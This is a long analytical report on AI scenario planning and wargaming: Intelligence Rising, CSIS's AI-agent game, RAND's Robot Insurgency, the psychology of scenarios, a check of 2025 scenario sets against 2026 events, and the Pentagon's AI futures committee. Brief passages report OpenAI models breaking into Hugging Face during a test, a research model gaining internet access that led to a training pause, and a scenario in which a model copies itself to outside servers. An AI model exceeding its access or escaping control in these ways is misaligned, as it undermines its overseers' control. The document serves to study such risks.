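The player rolls a 4 and a 2. The extra point brings the total to 7, so the action barely succeeds. The umpire rules that the model arrives but Washington finds out within a week. Washington's player must now decide whether to punish the company, close the loophole or offer the ministry a deal.

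None of the ministry's four original scenarios included a company bypassing its own government. After a dozen moves, the record of the game is a rough draft of a new scenario, with the reason for each event and the objections raised to it. The analysts still have to edit it, because players tend to leave events unresolved and forget earlier promises.

The percentages come from the dice and don't measure how likely a real company is to do this. The umpire could skip the dice, but rolling them forces players to deal with failures that nobody would have chosen to write.

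A persuasive player can also win an argument with a weak case. If no player knows much about chips, nobody will object when the player representing Beijing builds a chip factory in a year. The umpire should have a few reference figures ready, such as Sytsma's range for how long a chip factory takes to build.

### Intelligence Rising, 2020–2024

Intelligence Rising, an earlier AI game, gives players more control over events than the "Day After" exercises do. It began in 2018 as unstructured role-play, and its designers gave it firmer rules in 2019. Teams play at least four governments or technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, which compete to develop "radically transformative AI". In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, totalling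 almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

The facilitators remembered several patterns:

- Theft of AI models or algorithms was among the most common events.
- Companies usually sided with their home government. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.
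- Governments reacted slowly, and cooperation usually required pressure from the top, such as a government partnership with companies or outright nationalisation.
- Conflict over Taiwan came up often but didn't decide the outcome. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it.

The simultaneous arrival in the game contrasts with Sytsma's simulations, in which the leader often pulled far ahead. Neither result shows how often such an outcome would occur in reality, and the game's result may depend on rules that keep every team in contention.

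The evidence is also limited because the patterns rest on the recollections of three facilitators who had spent years running the game, although an independent interviewer questioned them in a structured way. Their summary mostly uses words like "often" and "generally" rather than counts. One purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers had a reason to include many of them.

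The facilitators also found that Americans weren't good at switching between playing presidents of different parties. If Americans find it hard to play their own politicians, they may well do worse at playing China's leaders. The facilitators reported that China was generally more consistent and rational than America in reducing risks. That may be true of the real Chinese government, or only of the way the players imagined it.

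### Language models as players

*Red Kraken* describes a game that the Washington think tank CSIS ran on 21 July 2026, in which an AI agent of the same name played Beijing against a bipartisan group from two committees of the House of Representatives. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario was set in summer 2027, with Taiwan effectively under quarantine and Chinese hackers preparing to slow the movement of American forces.

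Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as logistics software and sensor data. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

The Americans spread their tokens widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports, causing delays of three to five days. In the second move it attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers with their customers. In the third it attacked AI logistics software that the Americans had left undefended and tried to corrupt the data used to schedule cargo.

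CSIS concluded that the game showed how effectively a trained agent could mimic Beijing, and proposed that Congress test draft laws against such agents. One game is weak evidence that an agent can do this, partly because the rules reward the same behaviour in any attacker. If each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each of ten targets, the attacker can win four targets by putting five tokens on each and ignoring the other six. A short computer program could find that strategy without any information about Chinese doctrine.

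CSIS also noted that the attacks resembled the work of two real Chinese hacking groups, Volt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon. The agent was trained on records of Chinese hacking, so some resemblance is unsurprising. A better test would be to leave the most recent operations out of the training data and see whether the agent produced anything similar to them. CSIS could also have several China specialists play Beijing from the same position and compare their moves with the agent's.

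Language models are still useful as players because they cost little to run and can repeat a game many times. The ministry could have one attack its networks in a hundred games overnight, varying the warning time or the supplier's willingness to help, and look for defences that repeatedly fail. People could then play the most interesting games themselves. But all hundred games would reflect the habits of one model, much as Ross and Ross's five simulated experts shared the same training data.

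### What a game can and can't show

Analysts can't get probabilities from any of these games. RAND set its Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack came. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed a much smaller incident, in which its models had broken into the AI community site Hugging Face while trying to complete a test. RAND had chosen its scenario for the size of the danger and didn't claim to know how likely it was, so neither fact makes it a good or bad forecast.

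Agreement among players can also be misleading. The designers of the 26 economic games gave players scenarios about economic disruption, and players in nearly all the games worried about mass displacement of workers. The agreement shows that players found the danger believable and thought the safety nets inadequate, but not how many jobs AGI would eliminate.

Games are better at finding missing plans. If nobody in the room knows who can order a company to shut down its robots, an official can check the next day whether anyone has that power. A problem like this is worth checking even if only one player mentions it. The unreliable telecommunications in Robot Insurgency came up in a single run, but they could have ruined the plans of all four groups.

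#### The briefing fixes the threat

The designers of a seminar game choose the threat, so players can become well prepared for the wrong one. In the scenario of a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In October 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran, Lawson observed that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

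A sponsor can also choose a crisis that suits its interests. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, while hurrying to educate members of Congress. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is sensible, but compares such exercises to marketing because the companies use them to tell lawmakers their preferred story.

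RAND doesn't sell AI models, but the donors who funded its Robot Insurgency included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who both fund work on the dangers of AI. RAND says donors don't influence its findings. A ministry that uses somebody else's game should still ask who chose the crisis and what they left out.

#### The roles decide who can act

In the versions of the "Day After" exercises with a simulated National Security Council, all the players are on the same side, and nobody plays Beijing, the AI company or the rogue AI. In Two Moonshots, the company asks Washington for help, but no player can make it threaten to move abroad if Washington refuses. These exercises therefore show how colleagues disagree, but not how an opponent would respond.

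A matrix game can assign a player to the company. It could also assign one to a rogue AI, although that player would have to guess its aims. The designers should write down a few possible aims beforehand and give different ones to different groups. Otherwise, players may base the AI's behaviour on film villains.

#### Volunteers don't face the consequences

For Robot Insurgency, RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or might be affected by AGI, then added people whom invitees recommended and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. These participants probably took a rogue AI more seriously than an average cabinet would. None of them risked losing a job, an election or a relative because of a bad decision in the two-hour game, so even a former deputy secretary might be bolder than in office.

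Smith and colleagues argue that breadth matters more than depth when so little is known about AGI. They kept the exercise short so that they could repeat it with people from different backgrounds and look for issues that kept coming up. This is a reasonable response to the concern that results depend on who plays, and the agreement between the all-official group and the group of mostly junior analysts supports it. But the crisis and the roles stay the same when new players repeat the game, and RAND's own analysts pick out the important issues each time. Outside researchers could read the same notes and see whether they pick out the same issues.

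RAND also plans to change the scenarios themselves. In a later version of Robot Insurgency, for example, players may be able to identify the attacker quickly. If they still can't agree on a response, slow attribution wasn't their main problem. The ministry could do the same on a small budget. With four runs, it could play its crisis twice with different people each time, once with a new capability that earlier players asked for, and once with somebody from outside the ministry playing the American supplier.

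## Judging a scenario set and its effect on decisions

The European ministry with the borrowed American model has now built its scenarios, had critics challenge them and played one as a game. Before anyone uses the set for planning, somebody who didn't write it should judge whether it is good enough. Later, the ministry will want to know whether the scenarios changed any decisions.

### A reviewer's checklist

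A reviewer needs the scenarios and the team's notes on how it made them. The last column of the table below applies each test to the ministry's first matrix, whose axes were the speed of AI progress and which state was in the lead.

| What to check | How to test it | The ministry's first matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible causes | Pick three turning points and ask who or what caused each one | Weak in "The Forbidden Upgrade", which depends on a chip-saving method that nobody has found yet |
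| Internal consistency | List the facts of each story year by year and look for two that can't both be true | Weak in "Good Enough", where China takes the lead but nobody explains where it got the chips |
| Real difference | Remove the titles and ask officials what they would decide in each scenario | Fails for the forty specialists, who are enough in both slow futures and too few in both fast ones |
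| Coverage | Ask people who haven't read the set for ten events that would hurt the ministry, and count how many could happen in at least one scenario | Fails, because the model never escapes control and the supplier never walks away |
| Challenge to the sponsor | Have the sponsor write down five expectations, then look for a scenario that breaks each one | Passes in part, because Washington is a difficult ally in both fast futures |
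| Usable signposts | Give two people the signposts and last year's news, and see whether they agree on which have appeared | Passes for the gap between Chinese and American models, which has a date and a number |
| Published method | See whether an outsider can find out which futures the team rejected and why | Fails until the ministry publishes its drivers and its reasons |

For the decision about specialists, the four scenarios are no more useful than two. The ministry's diplomats would still find all four useful, because they would face quite different problems under an American lead than under a Chinese one. The reviewer therefore has to know which decision the set is for.

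Some of these tests conflict. A team can make its set more consistent by deleting the strangest future, which may be the only one that challenges the sponsor. The checklist is also based on reasoning about what scenarios are for, and there is little evidence that sets which pass it lead to better decisions.

### Did it come true?

A single scenario should not be judged by whether it came true, though officials who look back at an old one usually judge it that way. Nearly all good scenarios fail to come true, because each added step makes a scenario less likely. A story with ten steps that are each 80 per cent likely to follow from the last has only an 11 per cent chance of happening. Even with four such stories, the chance that one of them happens is at most 43 per cent.

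A fair test of a whole scenario set is whether someone who had read all the scenarios would have been prepared for what happened. If the main events of a year would have astonished a careful reader, the set was too narrow. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds a basis for this test in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who judged possible events by how much they would surprise people. Several rival futures can be unsurprising at the same time, whereas their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

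A team can unfairly pass this test by being vague. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn from old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, partly because forecasters had often worded them too loosely to judge.

Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock criticised the US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends reports in "Trending Upward", an article in *Foreign Policy*. The Washington Times (2012) considered the edition released in January 2001 the biggest miss. That report predicted that terrorist groups would keep finding ways to attack American military and diplomatic facilities abroad, but it mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of an attack on American soil. Horowitz told the newspaper that people inside and outside the intelligence agencies had seen the trend, but that there hadn't been enough imagination.

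The sentence about terrorism was a correct forecast, but it was almost impossible to get wrong and nearly useless as preparation for September 2001. The council would still have received credit for it if forecasts were scored by counting correct statements.

A list of famous misses doesn't measure accuracy, because it leaves out the correct forecasts and how hard they were to make. *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, by Wirtz and George, assesses the forecasts in *Global Trends 2025* and identifies several analytical biases that shaped them. Identifying biases is probably more useful to the next team than an accuracy score, since the same bias can affect a report on a different subject.

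### What scenarios do to judgement

Even a good set could make its readers' judgement worse. Psychologists have tested this for three decades, with results that seem to conflict.

#### Tetlock's 158 per cent

Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop, in a study that the economist Bryan Caplan summarised on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, so the exercise made them less accurate.

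The experts most affected by the error were subject specialists who drew on many different ideas. Tetlock called such people foxes, and they usually predict better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. The hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the odd futures.

Suppose an official gives the ministry a 20 per cent chance of losing its model by 2030 and an 80 per cent chance of keeping it. The official then reads four stories about how the loss could happen and judges each one separately, and the four estimates add up to more than 20 per cent.

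| How the ministry loses the model | Probability after reading |
|---|---|
| Spies steal it and Congress bans exports | 12% |
| Washington takes over the laboratories | 8% |
| The supplier goes bankrupt | 10% |
| The supplier drops small customers | 10% |
| **Total** | **40%** |

Suppose an official puts the chance of a loss at 20 per cent, then reads several stories about how it could happen and gives each a modest probability. If those probabilities add up to 40 per cent, the chance of loss has doubled. If the official also forgets to lower the 80 per cent first given to avoiding a loss, the total is 120 per cent. The simplest protection is to add up the numbers and make people correct them. Scaling everything down still leaves the chance of loss at 33 per cent, well above the original 20, so the official should also ask whether the stories contained any new evidence or were merely vivid.

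#### Wider ranges and narrower ones

In 1993 Schoemaker reported two experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges, the high and low values between which they expect a number to fall. People usually make these ranges too narrow. Schoemaker's business students, who forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, widened theirs after using scenarios.

According to Schoemaker, scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People find detailed stories more believable than they should, but this can make an overconfident person take other futures seriously. This account also explains Tetlock's result quite well, because the same effect that helps someone with a narrow view will harm someone whose probabilities were already about right. The Canadian intelligence analysts whom Mandel and Barnes found underconfident might not need this correction.

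Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996. Psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population than a control group that read none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two possible reasons for the conflict: Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about what they were forecasting. A third student experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded. The students also thought their decisions were better, which is weak evidence that they had improved.

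#### Experts with real decisions

Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenarios affect practitioners by running workshops for three American transport bodies that were planning 30 years ahead. The participants included company heads, freight managers and government planners, and the hosts told them that their views would inform real plans.

The experts first recorded which investments they would make and how confident they were. The researchers grouped similar experts and, within each group, randomly assigned each person to one scenario. Each expert studied their assigned scenario and judged the investments again. In the afternoon they heard about the other scenarios and judged the investments a third time.

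In the second workshop, at a seaport, the experts changed 69 per cent of their judgements between the first round and the last. Their average confidence barely changed, going from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. Many individuals' confidence rose or fell, but these changes cancelled out. The first workshop showed the same pattern.

Reading one scenario moved experts towards investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about an investment, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their assigned scenario, and 69 per cent were against it if it was wasteful there. A minister who reads only "The Waiting List" will therefore probably favour investments that work in that scenario. Experts who began completely certain changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, about half the overall rate, so those who most needed their views challenged may have been the least likely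 to change them.

The third workshop tested whether taking part changed experts' investment choices, which matters more for planning. Twenty-seven experts chose how to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for later decisions. The experts chose specific projects 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. Support for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

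This is the best evidence that scenarios do what their supporters want. But the workshops had no control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have had a similar effect. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible options, and no participant was accountable for the results. And flexibility isn't always wise. If training specialists takes three years, a ministry that keeps its options open until 2029 has in effect decided to go without those specialists until at least 2032.

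#### A forecasting tournament

The largest of these experiments did have a control group. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. In its first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, training in probability or no training. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees. It also addressed Tetlock's problem by warning them against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent.

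The researchers measured errors with Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who always answers 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table gives simple averages of the published scores for people who worked alone, worked alone but saw others' forecasts, or worked in teams.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
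| Scenarios | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In the forecasting tournament, people with scenario training did better overall than people with no training, and people with probability training did better than both. On average, most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, when people knew least. This makes some sense, because imagining more futures should help most before the news has ruled many of them out. But questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so the results are weak evidence about scenarios that run to 2035.

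These experiments suggest that the ministry should collect people's probabilities before showing them the whole set of scenarios, then check at the end that the probabilities still add up. If the ministry wants a forecast, a short lesson in probability is a better use of its time.

### Testing the sets of 2025 against 2026

Several groups published AI scenarios in 2025, and analysts can now compare them with a year of events. The comparison is most interesting for CFG's set, because its five scenarios range from a stall to an intelligence explosion.

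#### The plateau that didn't arrive

In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, AI models in 2026 still make mistakes in basic reasoning, and AI agents lose track during long tasks. Companies run short of good data and investors lose interest, so progress has largely levelled off by late 2026.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

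However, "Plateau" holds up best in mathematics. CFG expected models to excel at maths and coding, where software can check the answers, and to struggle to apply those skills elsewhere. A computer-checked proof fits that expectation. AI research is a harder test because experiments take time and money. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

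Even so, the scenario's dates were wrong. Thousands of agents have worked on one problem for more than three days without losing track of it, and nothing in the autumn's results looks like a limit on progress. The error does little harm to CFG's set, because "Plateau" was one of five futures and others covered faster progress. A ministry that still uses the set should move the plateau to a later year rather than delete it. The ministry's backup model works in the future where progress is slow, so it needs to know what would bring that future about.

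#### Four events

Mathematics tests only one scenario. To test whether the sets had room for other kinds of event, an analyst could take four from the second half of 2026:

- **A halt to training.** OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).
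- **Calls to slow down.** Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).
- **Votes against data centres.** On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states and sided against data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026).
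- **A fall in AI shares.** An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

| Event | Nearest match in CFG's set | Nearest match in another set | How 2026 differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | "Diplomacy": a model copies itself to outside servers in late 2027, and the president asks companies to pause deployment | RAND's "The Corked Bottle": an accident leads to a treaty | One company stopped by itself and restarted after 11 days |
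| Calls to slow down | "Diplomacy": the most cautious American company calls for a pause in February 2029 | "AI 2027": one of the two endings is a slowdown | Rivals made the call together, more than two years earlier |
| Votes against data centres | "Plateau": people argue about AI's use of energy in 2026 | "AI 2027": 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Opponents used local ballots to stop buildings |
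| Fall in AI shares | "Plateau": shares nosedive after mid-2027, when a huge training run disappoints | "AI 2027": the stock market rises 30 per cent in 2026 | Shares fell while AI was advancing quickly |

On a generous reading, CFG allowed for all four. If a match also requires roughly the right cause and date, only the argument about energy comes close.

The fall in shares is the most instructive because it shows the danger of letting each driver take only one value in each story. In "Plateau", investors leave because the technology has stalled, but in 2026 they worried about financing and returns during the same weeks in which AI was solving famous problems. CFG's "Take-off" scenario does separate share prices from AI progress, with the stock market crashing in late 2029 while productivity soars, but there a terrorist attack with a virus causes the crash. A ministry that had treated falling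 AI shares as a sign of a plateau would have relaxed about attackers' AI after reading the news in November, even though that AI was still improving.

#### How little this shows

The four events are too weak a test to rank the scenario sets. Somebody picked them after the fact, knowing what the scenarios contained, and all four are mainly American. The standard for a match is also loose. A prediction as vague as "something will go wrong, people will object and investors will panic" would have matched most of them.

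The test also counts only events that happened. A fair score would include dramatic events that the scenarios described but that didn't happen, such as Beijing's merger of its AI projects in "AI 2027". Otherwise the longest set wins, because it contains the most events.

The ministry could do better with its own set. In January 2027 it could write down 20 dated events, half taken from the scenarios and half suggested by people who haven't read them. A year later, two outsiders could judge separately which events had happened and whether the scenarios had allowed for them.

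### From a report to a law

A scenario set can pass all these tests without affecting any decision. It usually has to get through several steps to influence one, and a reviewer can look for evidence at each step.

1. **Report.** The team publishes the scenarios. Downloads and press coverage show that people noticed them.
2. **Briefing.** An official reduces 60 pages to two. The reviewer should check which scenarios are left, because Phadnis and colleagues found that a single scenario pushes readers towards whatever suits it.
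3. **Plan.** Someone drafts a measure. The reviewer compares drafts from before and after the briefing.
4. **Budget.** The measure gets people and money, or it doesn't.
5. **Law.** For the largest changes, a legislature has to act, and its members will have heard from many other people.

Suppose that three months after a briefing on its scenarios, the ministry increases its number of specialists from forty to sixty. In those three months, the American supplier also raised its prices, hackers shut down a neighbouring country's tax office, and a new minister arrived. The scenario team will naturally credit its briefing, just as whoever wrote the report on the hack will credit that report.

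The official who commissioned the scenarios may also have wanted more specialists from the start. The evidence from business has a similar problem. Phadnis and colleagues cite a study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but point out that stronger companies may be more likely to do it. Some effects leave no trace, such as a bad project that nobody proposes because the scenarios made it look foolish.

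Lobbying makes credit still harder to assign. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, about the annual American defence act, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that it had helped a section on assessing AI models survive the final negotiations between the two chambers. It also listed a section on a committee for AI futures among the five wins. The group may well have helped, but every organisation that supported a successful provision has a reason to claim credit, and none reports which provisions would have passed without its support.

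### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

That committee comes closest to a documented case of Congress turning concern about AI futures into law. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required the defence secretary to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". A broader version, which called it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", became section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025.

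The committee's duties, set out in full in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), seem to cover much of the work that scenario teams do. The committee has to analyse how AI might develop towards AGI over several time horizons and what adversaries might do with it. It also has to work out how commanders could keep control of AI systems and override them, what money and staff the department would need, and how to defend against an enemy's advanced AI.

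The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the group, and the second-in-command of each armed service is a member. People this senior can fund work based on a finding, which removes two of the points where findings are most likely to fail to influence decisions. But they also have the narrow range of views that worried the designers of expert panels. The act lets representatives of defence innovation centres join, but reserves no seats for AI companies, allies or the State Department.

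The order of events is consistent with scenarios having caused some of this, since RAND and the AI Futures Project both published well-known work in 2025. But the act contains no mention of scenarios or citation of any study, and Congress had plenty of other reasons to think about AGI that year. To show influence, a researcher would need something like a staff member's notes, or a passage in a draft that matched a scenario study and no other source. The change of name between July and December would be a good place to start, because whoever argued for "futures" over "AGI" may remember why.

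The act set a 1 April 2026 deadline for creating the committee and requires it to meet at least every three months. By early December 2026, the Pentagon had apparently not announced that the committee existed. The committee may be meeting quietly or may never have started.

Other signs are discouraging. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has a seat on the committee by law. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found in November that this officer's organisation had become the "Super Intelligence Office" and that its website named only two of its leaders. None of this shows that the committee has failed, but it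 makes the committee harder for outsiders to check.

Readers will soon have a better chance to judge the scenarios and their effect on decisions. The deputy secretary must give Congress a report on the committee's findings by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Readers could apply the reviewer's checklist to it, then check whether any of its measures appear in the next defence budget. They will have to be quick, because the committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.
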